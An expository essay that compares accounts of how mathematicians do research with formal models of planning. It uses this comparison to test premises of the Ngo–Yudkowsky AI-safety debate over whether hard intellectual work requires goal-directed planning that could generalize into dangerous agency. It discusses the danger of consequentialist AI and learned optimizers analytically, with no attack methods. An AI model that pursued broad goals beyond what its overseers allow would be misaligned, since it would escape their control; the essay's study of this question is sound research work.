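# How mathematicians say research proceeds, and whether it resembles planning toward a goal

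## What is being compared

Research mathematicians look for mathematical facts that nobody yet knows and try to prove them. Mathematicians from Henri Poincaré, around 1900, to Terence Tao today have described how they do this, and their accounts differ. Some mathematicians describe searching with a goal in mind, some describe ideas that came to them unprompted after a rest, and some describe long periods of exploring without a goal. Computer scientists and psychologists have exact models of planning, in which a thinker represents a desired outcome and chooses steps by whether they lead to it. It is not yet known how well those models fit what mathematicians do.

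The question matters for AI because one argument for expecting dangerous AI assumes that hard intellectual work requires this kind of planning. AI systems now do such work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude and released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

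### What research consists of

A very small piece of mathematics is enough to show the parts. Add up the odd numbers in order: 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, then 16. These are the squares of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so someone may guess that the first n odd numbers always sum to n squared:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

Mathematicians call such a guess a conjecture. Corradetti (2026) points out in *Mathematical Reality Capture* that this one stands for infinitely many equalities, and that checking even very many of them does not prove the rest. A proof has to work for every n. Examples can suggest conjectures and also refute them. If someone drops the condition that the sum starts at 1, and guesses that any run of consecutive odd numbers adds up to a square, 3 + 5 = 8 refutes the guess. Definitions can also lead to questions. Geometers use the word "gnomon" for a piece that enlarges a figure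 while keeping its shape, and anyone who knows the word can ask what the gnomons of a square or a triangle are.

Research cycles through these activities. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, name three stages: discovering a pattern, proving it and constructing counterexamples. Liu's loop has six stages because it continues past the proof to checking it, understanding why it works, communicating it and applying it elsewhere.

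In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), eleven research mathematicians in all, set AI systems ten questions from their own unpublished work. They describe proving a well-formed statement, the only part of research outsiders tend to picture, as the final and best-specified stage. They hold that most of the important work comes earlier, in figuring out what the question is and developing a framework in which someone can answer it. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns three-dimensional spheres. Before Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics to explain how such objects change.

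Research also differs from solving competition problems. *Problem Solving and Research* (Khovanova and Stanley, 2009) explains the difference to students who are good at contests. A contestant knows that a solution exists, often knows the answer and lacks only the proof, and has about an hour, so the main idea must come within minutes. A researcher may spend years on a problem with no guarantee of a solution, but can put it aside and come back to it. Showing that an idea fails counts as progress in research because it rules out a possibility. Researchers also eventually have to pose problems as well as solve them. Sometimes they start with only a puzzling observation, such as that most terms of a sequence end in 9, and try to explain it.

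Liu grants that contests resemble chess, with a fixed syllabus and a large archive of past problems to train on. Research has no fixed set of moves. A statement may even be undecidable, like the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. So although evidence about how people solve contest problems is much easier to collect, it can't settle how research proceeds.

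### The parts of a planning model

In computer science a planning problem has an exact form. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, build theirs from a set of states, one of which is the starting state, a set of actions, a function that gives the state each action leads to, and a set of goal states. With a rule for choosing among the actions, a planner has five parts:

- states, the situations the thinker could be in;
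- steps, the things the thinker can do in each state;
- a prediction, for each state and step, of the state that follows;
- a goal or a score, which marks some states as success or gives every state a number;
- a rule for choosing a step in the light of the other four.

In one example of planning, a person wants to leave home. The person is inside or outside, has the keys or doesn't, and the door is locked or open, which makes eight possible states. The person starts inside, without the keys, behind a locked door. The goal is to be outside with the keys, whether the door is locked or open. With the keys, the person can open the door, and once it is open, they can leave. "Get keys, open door, leave" is a plan because its predicted final state is one of the goal states.

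Where outcomes are uncertain, a score can replace the yes-or-no goal. The psychologists Solway and Botvinick (2012), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, write p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that step a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R(s′) for the reward of arriving there. For a single step, the planner picks the a with the largest value of

Σ p(s′ | s, a) · R(s′)

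which is the average reward over all the states the step might lead to, each weighted by its probability. For a sequence of steps the planner adds up the expected rewards as far as some horizon. Consequentialist planning is the general name for all of this: choosing steps by predicting what they lead to and comparing that with a represented goal.

The states need not be places, and the steps need not be movements. *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* includes reading the fine print of a document and fetching a screwdriver among its examples of steps. In the odd-numbers problem, a state could be whatever the solver has established about the sum so far, a step could be any valid way of rewriting the sum, and the goal could be an expression with no dots.

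Research fits the model poorly in two ways. First, the simplest version assumes a finite number of states. Aiello and Georgievski note that if the number is infinite, a program can be guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, but may run forever if none does. A mathematician looking for a proof is in much the same position, since no number of failed attempts shows that there is no proof. Second, the basic model takes the list of available steps as given, but someone who invents a useful definition adds to that list.

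### Four things called goal-directed

Writers apply the phrase "goal-directed" to at least four kinds of behaviour, and much of the disagreement over whether mathematical research is goal-directed comes from switching between them. Each kind can lead a mathematician to a formula for the sum of the first n odd numbers.

Lookahead means working out the results of possible steps, perhaps several steps ahead, before taking one. Suppose the solver wants a formula without dots but doesn't yet know what it will be. The solver thinks of three rewritings.

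1. Add neighbours in pairs, so that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + … becomes 4 + 12 + …. This is four times a sum of the same kind, half as long. The dots are still there.
2. Split every term into an even number minus 1. This gives 2(1 + 2 + … + n) − n, which still has dots. But a solver who remembers that 1 + 2 + … + n equals n(n + 1)/2 can see one step further, to n(n + 1) − n, which is n².
3. Write the sum out again underneath, in reverse order. Now 1 stands over 2n − 1, 3 stands over 2n − 3, and every column adds up to 2n. There are n columns, so the two rows together make 2n² and one row makes n².

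A solver who considers these mentally, rejects the first and writes down the third has planned in the full sense. The goal here was only a description of the kind of answer wanted.

A solver who works backward already suspects that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n², and asks what would be enough to prove it. It would be enough if the sum and n² were equal at n = 1 and always grew by the same amount from then on. The sum grows by the next odd number, 2n + 1, so it is enough to show that (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which follows from multiplying out (n + 1)². Working backward can also reduce the search a planning program has to do. If the goal is to hold one particular key out of ten, a forward search may have to try picking up each key, while a backward search considers only the action that produces the goal. This is still planning, with a represented goal and knowledge of what the steps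 do. In the odd-numbers case, though, the solver needed the answer in advance, which a researcher often lacks.

Many people recognize 1, 4, 9, 16 as squares right away. A slower solver could find the pattern by climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that improve a score. Suppose it tries formulas of the form n × (n + c) and scores each by its total error over the first four sums. With c = 2 the formula gives 3, 8, 15 and 24, a total error of 20. With c = 1 the error falls to 10, and with c = 0 it is zero. At c = −1 it rises to 10 again, so the solver stops at n × n. Aiello and Georgievski describe programs of this type, called local search, which keep only the current state, check its immediate successors and don't store the path behind them. Such a program represents a score and predicts one step ahead, but it doesn't represent a route. The score measures only how well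 a formula fits four cases, and gives no information about how to prove anything.

The remaining kind of behaviour reaches an outcome without representing it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle although nothing inside the cap searches for a way to do so. The person who designed the cap did that search earlier. The paper reserves "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. By that standard, the climber above is an optimizer and most plants are not.

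The mathematical counterpart is someone playing with square tiles for no set purpose. Starting with one tile, the player makes a bigger square by laying tiles along two adjacent sides and filling the corner, which takes 3 tiles. The next layer takes 5, and the next 7. Each layer is an L. Around a square with n tiles on a side, it has n tiles along one side, n along the other and one in the corner, or 2n + 1 in all. At some point the player notices that the layers are the odd numbers and that the tiles form a square after each layer, so the first n odd numbers add up to n². The player may have had some other aim, such as a tidy pattern, but wasn't trying to find the sum of the odd numbers. The play also leads to new questions. For example, cutting a multiplication table into the same L-shaped layers shows that 1³ + 2³ + … + n³ is the square of 1 + 2 + … + n.

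Habit can also produce the same written steps as planning. A student who learned at school to write a sum out twice, once in reverse, may do so whenever they see a sum with an ellipsis, without foreseeing how it will help.

Some would say the fourth kind has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goals need not be inside an agent, and that goal-directed behaviour can emerge from an agent's interaction with its surroundings. That may be a reasonable use of the phrase, but it is too broad for this comparison, which is about the difference between the tile player and the solver who looks ahead, because both could count as goal-directed.

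### Telling them apart

Success is a poor guide to whether something has a goal. The bottle cap gets its result without one, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent crossing a grid can pursue its target sensibly and still miss it because its beliefs about the grid are mistaken.

Psychologists have a better test, in which a rat learns to pull a chain for one food and press a lever for another. The experimenters then let it eat its fill of the first food, or pair that food with illness. If the rat promptly stops pulling the chain, Solway and Botvinick explain, it must have combined its knowledge of what the chain produces with its knowledge of what that food is now worth. A rat acting from habit would go on pulling. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat this readiness to combine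 old knowledge with new as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. One could try something similar on the people above by telling them, halfway through, that the formula is in every textbook. Anyone working toward a new formula would then have no reason to continue, but the tile player still would.

Nobody can run that test on a published theorem, and the proof itself shows little about how it was found. Any of these people could hand in the following proof. For n = 1, both sides equal 1. If the first n odd numbers sum to n², adding the next one gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)², so the formula holds for every n. Even the solver who found the reversed rows might prefer this version because it is shorter. Published papers are mostly written like this. Liu says they leave out the reasoning, the intuition and the failed attempts, and lists this among the difficulties of research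 mathematics.

Evidence about the route therefore has to come from elsewhere:

- recollection, in which mathematicians describe their own discoveries, often years afterwards;
- interviews, in which a researcher puts the same questions to many of them;
- records made at the time, such as notebooks, letters and online discussions, of which *CrowdMath* (2026) is a recent collection, drawn from groups of people working together on open problems;
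- film of mathematicians at work;
- AI transcripts, including the chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working toward its answer.

The last kind is the newest, and mathematicians have begun to ask for it. When Abouzaid and colleagues published their ten questions, they asked people who tried them on an AI system to share their results, ideally with the complete transcript.

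## The claim that hard problems require planning over outcomes

The strongest claim that research requires planning comes from a debate about AI safety. In September 2021, two researchers in that field, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, began a long argument on a chat server about how hard it will be to keep advanced AI under control. Ngo hoped that an AI could do valuable intellectual work without being a system that pursues aims in the world. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the two would be much harder to separate than Ngo hoped. His colleague Nate Soares moderated and wrote up parts of the case. Early on, Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone.

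Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any of this his main argument. He considers it background, and says he dwells on it only because others dispute it.

### Three premises

The argument is scattered over several days of chat. Put in order, it has three premises:

1. A hard problem has few solutions among a very large number of candidates.
2. Finding one of them requires choosing steps by where they lead.
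3. Whatever does this choosing is general, so a thinker that can do it in one subject is close to being able to do it in others.

If all three hold, an AI that can do hard research contains a planner that could also work on other things. It might still have no aims beyond mathematics.

Yudkowsky describes a problem as a search for an input whose result scores well. A function f turns each input x into a result, a function s scores results, and the solver needs an x for which s(f(x)) is high. In mathematics, x could be a sequence of steps and f(x) whatever those steps establish, with a score of 1 if that is the desired theorem and 0 otherwise.

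A made-up example shows why the first premise matters. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the solver has ten options at each. The search space then contains 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of steps. Even if a million of them are proofs, a solver choosing at random succeeds about once in 10⁴⁴ tries. Now suppose the solver has good habits and uses them to rule out eight of the ten options at every step, without ever ruling out a proof. That leaves 2⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁵, and a solver choosing among them at random succeeds about once in a billion tries.

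The second solver has done most of the work without looking ahead, so the first premise doesn't imply the second. Something has to connect the choice of a step to its eventual success, but habits shaped by earlier successes can do that too.

For the second premise Yudkowsky compares a person who pursues a goal with a bureaucrat who follows a book of rules. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated actions. A rulebook that worked as well as a goal would need a vast number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that". A thinker who can observe, predict and search doesn't need the book. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, summarized the debate for his newsletter. As Shah (2022) puts Yudkowsky's position, the simplest way to get a plan that works is to forecast what might happen, consider the obstacles and look for routes around them, and long lists of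 shallow heuristics probably won't be enough. (A heuristic is a rule of thumb that picks promising steps without examining all of them.)

Soares adds that the parts of a plan must not work against each other. Someone who trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange. He compares a good plan to a laser, in which all the light is in step. He says that the more actions a plan successfully chains together, the more it looks as though it is directed at a single aim.

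Yudkowsky illustrates this with arithmetic. After a long chain of correct reasoning about numbers, the conclusion is still true and still about numbers, although nothing in the reasoner's head compares each statement with all the numbers there are. This is a good example of order without central control, but it does little to support the second premise, which is about direction. Valid steps preserve truth whatever the reasoner is aiming at, so they don't supply a direction. Someone could repeatedly expand and factor the same expression without making a mistake or any progress.

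The evidence for the third premise is mostly human history. People can design cars even though they have no part of the brain for it, as they do for vision. Evolution selected their ancestors for skills such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, and people used the resulting brains to build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky compares an AI for one intellectual task to an AI that drives only red cars. It may never drive a blue car, but its skill will carry over to blue cars unless its designers take special trouble to prevent that.

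Yudkowsky makes an exception for machine mathematics. He thought that a fairly shallow system might prove the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c for which a + b = c. It would do so by memorizing huge numbers of proof patterns and searching very deeply, without ever abstracting mathematics as people do. In comments on a later write-up of Ngo's views, he said he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. The AI-assisted proof of November 2026 therefore neither contradicts him nor gives him much support, since he had already allowed for a system that could produce such a proof without the general ability he worries about. The imagined ABC prover still searches, so for machine mathematics he keeps the second premise and gives up the third.

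### How Yudkowsky thinks people discover things

He makes no such exception for human mathematicians. "Human math is very much about goals", he told Ngo, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He thought a mathematician built like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might be possible, but would need an outer program to direct the search. His model for that program was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which looks ahead through possible moves.

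He gave a fuller description that November, when Shah and Yudkowsky discussed what an AI would have to learn to write good scientific text. A scientist, he said, thinks of hypotheses that could account for the data, notices where they fail, and changes them until the errors go away. The scientist is building a mental construct whose purpose is to predict well. Someone who studies the orbits of planets before calculus exists will invent calculus as a lasting tool for building such constructs. The scientist works backward from the desired prediction and forward from the hypotheses or altered versions of them.

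Shah checked his understanding by applying this to research on neural networks. Suppose the goal is a theory that explains known observations and predicts new ones. One puzzling observation is "double descent", in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the network grows. The researcher works backward by looking for hypotheses that would explain double descent, and forward by taking measurements that are already possible and seeing what they suggest. Yudkowsky accepted this, though he would have preferred an example from a field that people understand better.

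The description also covers inventing a concept, which the basic planning model did not adequately cover. Yudkowsky describes the inventor of calculus as creating new steps on purpose. We can ask mathematicians whether they invent their definitions that way.

In a second log, Ngo and Yudkowsky argue about the evidence for the theory, and Yudkowsky says there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He argues that if strong pressure for good outcomes didn't produce minds that choose actions by their predicted outcomes, people wouldn't think that way. This argument depends on people actually thinking that way. If mathematicians think differently when doing some of the hardest intellectual work there is, one of his two examples is a good deal weaker.

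Yudkowsky could reply in two ways, only one of which leaves anything to test. The first is that planning doesn't have to happen in words. When Ngo observed that people often follow concepts such as honour without seeing them as means to an end, Yudkowsky said that they were still planning but lacked insight into themselves. That is plausible, so a mathematician who says "I wasn't planning anything" hasn't settled whether they were, though other evidence could.

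The second reply is that the work itself can contain the planning, even if the worker does none. Yudkowsky imagines a time machine that, without any thought, emits whatever output will lead to more paperclips. He counts that output as consequentialist too. He also describes a cat that fails to catch a mouse. The failure adjusts patterns throughout the cat's brain, and next time the cat looks up the adjusted patterns, which point toward catching mice because of how they were formed. By this standard, a mathematician who picks the right lemma out of trained habit is a consequentialist, and so is anyone else who succeeds at something difficult. Reports of how people think could not count against so broad a claim, but they can count for or against the narrower claim that the thinker does the planning.

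### Choosing what to think about

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would resemble the brain, describes an idea he calls reinforcement learning on thoughts, which he considers close to Yudkowsky's description of science. In reinforcement learning, actions that are rewarded become more likely. Byrnes applies this to thinking by treating thoughts as the actions.

In the odd-numbers problem, a solver might write the sum out in reverse only because that thought seems more promising than the others. The solver can do this without foreseeing the formula n², or even the next line. If it works, similar thoughts will seem more attractive in later problems.

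This makes the planning claim easier to believe about research, because nobody can look ahead to a theorem they can't yet state. It also weakens the claim, because a thinker could estimate a thought's value either by working out where it leads, which is lookahead, or by having learned that thoughts of that kind tend to help, which is closer to habit. The difference matters for whether mathematicians plan, though it may not matter much for Byrnes's use of the idea, which is to argue that a sufficiently capable AI must be trying to do something.

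### Ngo: understanding without much agency

Ngo thinks AI systems could understand the world far better than people do while being much less agentic. By agency he roughly means having large-scale motives and being able to pursue them for a long time. A system that has mainly learned to predict would by default lack much of what people use to act on their goals. Training could also leave out particular skills. His example is an AI that is excellent at running experiments for a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory.

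Ngo thinks people are a misleading guide to whether hard problems require planning over outcomes. People pursue goals because of emotions and drives that evolution gave them while they were trying to survive, and evolution did very little to make them good at science. He thinks an AI could learn mathematics from one system that sets problems and another that solves them, and could become far better than any human at proving theorems without having goals about anything else. Mathematics seems to him much more like pattern recognition than, say, running a company does.

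Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what proving theorems involves will always imagine it is more separable from other abilities than it is. He thought GPT-3 showed little because it had memorized many shallow patterns. Ngo agreed that one could test for shallowness by giving a system problems slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it failed. Yudkowsky began to say that he wouldn't be surprised if GPT-4 could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres, then conceded that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, had already shown that the two abilities were closely related.

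Ngo's best example is writing a poem line by line. He may plan only a few words ahead and consider only a couple of possibilities, but the finished poem can be long and highly optimized, so it is unclear whether this counts as planning. Yudkowsky answered that "planning is one way to succeed at search", and that the danger comes from the search when it is strong enough.

This answer may be right about danger. But if a search can succeed without planning, the second premise is false as a statement about how the thinker chooses steps, unless "where they lead" includes what a trained ear has learned from earlier poems. A proof could come about like the poem, with a mathematician who sees only the next line or two but has good enough taste to end up somewhere worthwhile. The poem can end anywhere good, though, whereas someone trying to prove a particular theorem has to reach that theorem.

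Ngo also distinguishes reasoning about consequences from being a consequentialist. An AI that describes the best plan for a hypothetical situation has to reason about consequences, but it needn't choose its answers to bring about any outcome. Yudkowsky agrees that such a system is possible and might be somewhat safer, but points out that anyone could give it the real situation as the hypothetical. The distinction doesn't weaken either position on mathematics, since a mathematician who plans a proof is planning regardless of their other goals.

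Ngo estimated that by the end of the conversations he had moved about 15% of the way toward Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it is for people to coordinate. He found Yudkowsky's intuitions about intelligence fairly plausible but not strong enough to support so much of the argument.

### Shah: heuristics that gradually improve

Shah declares himself in "violent agreement" that plans with a large effect on the world require reasoning about consequences, and he expects AI developers to eventually build systems that reason this way. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how they will get there. Shah expects heuristics to become continuously less shallow until the result is what Yudkowsky would call planning. He takes Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change from a large collection of heuristics to a system that plans.

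Soares says he expects something like a phase change. In his view, systems that memorize shallow patterns will neither save nor destroy the world, and the serious difficulties begin once AI can make plans whose parts all work together. He admits that GPT-3 surprised him and that he may keep being surprised.

In his write-up for Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo expected a gradual change because a system that memorizes more and more patterns has to start compressing them. It infers some parts from others, forms abstractions and slowly builds a model of the world. He doubted that even human intelligence required a sudden change in how brains work, since human brains closely resemble those of chimpanzees and the two species separated fairly recently. He attributed most of the difference in what they achieve to culture and to a number of small adaptations that directed human intelligence toward learning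 useful skills. He expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while still being far from general, just as earlier systems had mastered chess and Go without being good for much else.

Yudkowsky answered that the range from memorizing to understanding can be continuous and a particular kind of system can still get stuck partway along it. He doubted that training on text would get a system far enough. He saw children playing with Lego, early humans chipping handaxes, and mammals in general practising moving through space as stepping stones toward investigating causes and building things. He saw no similar path through text. Shah thought that training on text would eventually reach the same abilities, though not very efficiently. Language models have since gone a good deal further than Yudkowsky's doubt suggested, but developers have also added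 to their training, so the disagreement about text alone is hard to settle.

A sudden jump in results wouldn't settle the question either. Carl Shulman, commenting on Ngo's write-up, noted that a mind that makes fewer errors per step could gain disproportionately, because it could complete long chains of reasoning. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, a 100-step argument comes out right about 37% of the time. If each step goes wrong 0.1% of the time, it comes out right about 90% of the time. This could look like a new ability from outside, even though the solver would be doing the same thing more reliably.

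### What each view predicts about mathematicians

Ngo complained in the second log that if Yudkowsky's theory was as deep as it was supposed to be, it should have made some successful predictions that weren't already obvious. Yudkowsky offered predictions that were close to common sense, such as that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for another way to make it if a regulation blocks the first. Accounts of mathematical research are a better test, because the views have different implications and it isn't obvious which is right.

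If Yudkowsky and Soares are right in the narrower sense, mathematicians working on a hard result should usually have some idea what a step is for before they take it. They should write down intermediate aims before doing the work that reaches them. When a lemma turns out to be false, they should look for another route to the same theorem. When someone else proves the theorem first, they should abandon lemmas they wanted only for that proof. These patterns should be stronger for harder results, since habit may be enough for routine ones. It would count against the claim if mathematicians regularly reached major theorems through steps they had chosen for other reasons, without seeing where those steps led until they arrived, like the player with the square tiles. A few lucky accidents wouldn't be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that exploring is itself planning with a longer horizon,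 but then they should be able to show that mathematicians choose what to explore by what they expect to learn from it.

If Ngo is right, mathematicians should resemble his poet. They would know a great deal, recognize what to try next and seldom compare routes more than a few steps ahead. Skill at finding proofs should also have little to do with how persistently someone pursues distant aims. It would count strongly against his view if records made during the work showed long chains of subgoals guiding most of the important steps, or if good mathematicians lost most of their ability whenever they stopped keeping the final goal in mind.

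Shah agrees that planning is part of difficult work, so evidence that mathematicians plan doesn't count against his view. But he should expect planning to vary only in degree. Proving a major theorem should involve much the same mixture of planning and heuristics as proving a routine lemma, with better heuristics and somewhat deeper planning, and the way students work should change gradually as they become researchers. A clear, sudden change would count against his view, for instance if students relied on heuristics up to some point and then began to solve problems in a way absent from their earlier work.

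If Byrnes's idea of reinforcement learning on thoughts describes how mathematicians work, they should often find a line of thought promising before they can say why. That feeling should be right more often than chance and become more accurate with experience in a field. The idea would be a poor description if the feeling were unrelated to which lines of thought succeed, or if decisive ideas regularly came to people who had not been choosing among thoughts about the problem at all.

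## Research as guided search

The mathematician George Pólya wrote *How to Solve It* (1945), probably the best-known book of advice on solving mathematical problems. He assumes that the solver has a goal and far too many ways to proceed, and needs help choosing among them. Computer scientists later built the same assumption into programs, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers has spent years trying to work out how people choose. Of all the accounts of research, this one best supports Yudkowsky's claim that hard problems require choosing steps by where they lead. It is also detailed enough to show how much looking ahead the choice involves.

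### Pólya's advice

Pólya mostly gives his advice as questions. What would be enough to find the unknown? Do you know a related problem? Could you solve a special case, or a more general problem? One of his examples is finding the diagonal of a box from its length, width and height.

Working backward, the solver looks for a right-angled triangle that has the diagonal as its longest side and whose other two sides are known or can be found. The box's vertical edge and the diagonal of its floor are the other two sides of such a triangle. Finding the floor's diagonal is a related, easier problem, and Pythagoras's theorem gives its square as a² + b². The square of the box's diagonal is therefore a² + b² + c². Specialising provides a check, because a box of height zero is a rectangle, and setting c = 0 turns the formula back into Pythagoras's theorem. Generalising leads to the question of whether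 the same formula works for a four-dimensional box with one more square added, which it does.

Working backward keeps the solver focused on the original goal. Specialising and generalising replace the problem with another, and the solver often can't tell in advance whether the new problem will help. Pólya recommends them as ways of getting back to the original problem, but they can also lead a mathematician to end up working on something else.

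### Means-ends analysis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned heuristics of this kind into computer programs. Their Logic Theory Machine of 1956 proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013), in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, recount that Newell and Simon studied their own behaviour while proving theorems and gave the program the heuristics they noticed. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, used a method called means-ends analysis, which repeats four steps:

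1. Compare the current state with the goal and list the differences.
2. Pick the most important difference.
3. Look up a step that reduces differences of that kind.
4. If the step doesn't apply yet, make it a new goal to reach a state where it does.

Suppose the goal is to turn x² + 6x = 7 into a line that reads "x = some number". The main difference between the equation and the goal is that x appears twice in the equation. Writing the left side as a single square would leave only one x, but that requires x² + 6x + 9, which is (x + 3)². So the new goal is to get a 9 on the left. Adding 9 to both sides makes the equation longer, so a solver that kept only changes that shortened it would reject this step. But the step gives (x + 3)² = 16, so x + 3 is 4 or −4, and x is 1 or −7.

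This counts as planning, because the solver represents a goal and knows how each kind of step changes the distance to it. But it needs very little lookahead. The solver never imagines several complete solutions and compares them.

### What intermediate goals save

Suppose a proof takes 12 steps and the solver has ten choices at each. There are 10¹² possible sequences, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 32 years. Now suppose the solver knows three statements that the proof will pass through, after the third, sixth and ninth steps. The solver can then search the four three-step stretches one at a time. Each stretch has only 10³ possible sequences, so trying all 4 × 10³ would take four seconds at the same rate.

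Working backward helps for a similar reason. If each statement also has ten possible predecessors, searching six steps forward from the assumptions and six steps back from the goal produces about 2 × 10⁶ sequences. The solver then has to find where the two searches meet.

The search is easy once the solver has the three intermediate statements, so most of the difficulty is now in finding them. If the solver has 100 plausible candidates for each, there are 10⁶ combinations, and testing every combination from scratch means trying 4 × 10⁹ sequences. That is still 250 times fewer than with no intermediate goals, but with about 630 candidates for each, the advantage disappears.

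Pólya's specialising can reduce this difficulty too. Before trying to prove an intermediate statement, the solver can test it on a simple example and drop it if it fails. If this removes 90 of every 100 candidates, 1,000 combinations remain, or 4 × 10⁶ sequences. Ganesalingam and Gowers describe a program that Reiter wrote in the 1970s to prune its search in this way, and they think people do something similar all the time. Bigger steps can also shorten the search. Alan Bundy's group in Edinburgh wrote programs that used "proof plans", each standing for a familiar line of argument with many small steps. If one plan replaces four steps, the 12-step proof needs only three plans, and with ten choices for each plan there are 1,000 sequences.

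Most researchers in automated theorem proving preferred to let computers search. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP took eight days to settle the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for six decades. Nobody can do that much searching by hand, so people must search more selectively.

### Gowers's question

Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, asks why people can find proofs at all. Alan Turing's work implies that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Most computer scientists also believe that no practical algorithm can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length. Yet mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs.

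Gowers set up a research group on the question in 2022. In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, he writes that mathematicians look at a tiny fraction of possible statements rather than trying to settle arbitrary ones, and that the proofs they find have far more structure than the definition of a proof requires. He speculates that some short statements may have only bizarre proofs with no ideas in them, which nobody will ever discover because the search would take too long.

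This matters for the first premise of the argument for planning, that a hard problem has few solutions among very many candidates. The premise holds for a blind search. But people have proved only the theorems whose proofs they could find, and the number of possible sequences is a poor measure of how hard those proofs were to find.

Gowers is particularly interested in how little people backtrack. He discourages his group from writing programs that succeed by large searches, even when a computer could manage them, unless a mathematician would also have to search. A program that tries options no person would consider does not explain why nobody would consider them. He had already analysed several example problems in this way in a 2017 talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* He described the talk as in the spirit of Pólya, but with computers as the pupils.

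The program he wrote with Mohan Ganesalingam solves elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces, which are sets of points with distances between them. It writes its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose. If it gets stuck, it stops, because it cannot go back and try something else. He and Ganesalingam restricted it to routine problems, meaning those that people solve without consciously backtracking.

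### A motivated proof, step by step

Gowers calls a proof motivated if every step shows how someone could have thought of it. The idea goes back to a 1949 article by Pólya. Morris explains in *Motivated Proofs* that Pólya wanted readers to see that each step is correct and how it advances the argument. She adds that they should also see where the step came from. Gowers calls a step whose origin readers can't see a "rabbit out of a hat".

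Gowers (2022), in *Outline of a proof-finding algorithm*, works through a routine example. Call a set of points in the plane closed if every point outside it has some clear space around it, so that a disc centred on that point, perhaps a very small one, misses the set. The problem is to prove that if A and B are closed, then so is their union, the set of points that are in A or B or both. Leaving out some small logical moves, the proof goes like this:

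1. Replace "the union is closed" by what it means. Given a point x outside the union, the solver now has to find a radius δ such that the disc of radius δ around x misses the union.
2. Note that x is outside A and outside B.
3. Use the fact that A is closed to get a radius α such that the disc of radius α around x misses A. In the same way, get a radius β for B.
4. It isn't yet clear what δ should be, so leave it blank and carry on as though it had a value. Gowers calls such a blank a metavariable.
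5. Write out what δ has to achieve: every point closer to x than δ must be outside A and outside B.
6. Work backward. A point is outside A if it is closer to x than α, and outside B if it is closer than β. So it is enough that every point closer to x than δ is also closer than α and β.
7. For that, it is enough that δ is no bigger than α and no bigger than β.
8. Recall that the smaller of two positive numbers is positive and no bigger than either. Let δ be the smaller of α and β.

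A textbook might begin the main part of this proof with "let δ be the smaller of α and β", and the reader would learn the reason several lines later. Here the goal gradually determines δ, so nobody has to guess it.

The program chooses each move from a list in order of priority. It first tidies up, for example by splitting "outside A and outside B" into two facts, and then makes simple deductions, either forward from the assumptions or backward from the goal. Replacing a word by its definition is something of a last resort, and the program leaves a blank when it is a bit stuck. It can find the proof without working out where any move will lead. It represents the goal, and several moves operate directly on the goal, but it picks them because moves of that kind usually help. So working backward and choosing moves that usually help can be enough for routine proofs.

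### Where some search remains

Harder proofs require the solver to remember a theorem that the problem doesn't mention. Gowers (2022), in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, uses the Baire category theorem as his example. Roughly, it shows that a single point satisfies infinitely many conditions at once if each condition holds for almost all points in a particular sense. A proof would be unmotivated if it introduced this theorem for no apparent reason and only later used it, or if it derived a series of apparently pointless facts that happened to be exactly what the theorem needs.

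In Gowers's motivated version, the solver needs one point that satisfies every condition on an infinite list, and notices that it is easy to find a point for each condition separately. An experienced mathematician knows that there are only a few standard tools for getting from many points to a single one, and that these tools work only when each condition holds for almost all points. So the solver checks whether each condition does.

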